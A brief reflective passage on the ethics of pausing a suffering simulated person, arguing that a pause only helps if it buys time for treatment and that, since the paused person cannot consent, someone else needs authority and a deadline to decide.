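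Pausing someone who is in pain doesn't cure the pain. If the operator restarts the same state, the pain continues from where it stopped. A pause is useful if it gives the operator time to find a treatment or change the simulated conditions that cause the pain. If the person's future would be mostly suffering, staying paused might even be better for them than continuing to run. But a paused person can't ask to be restarted or agree to a longer pause, so someone else needs the authority to decide and a deadline for deciding.
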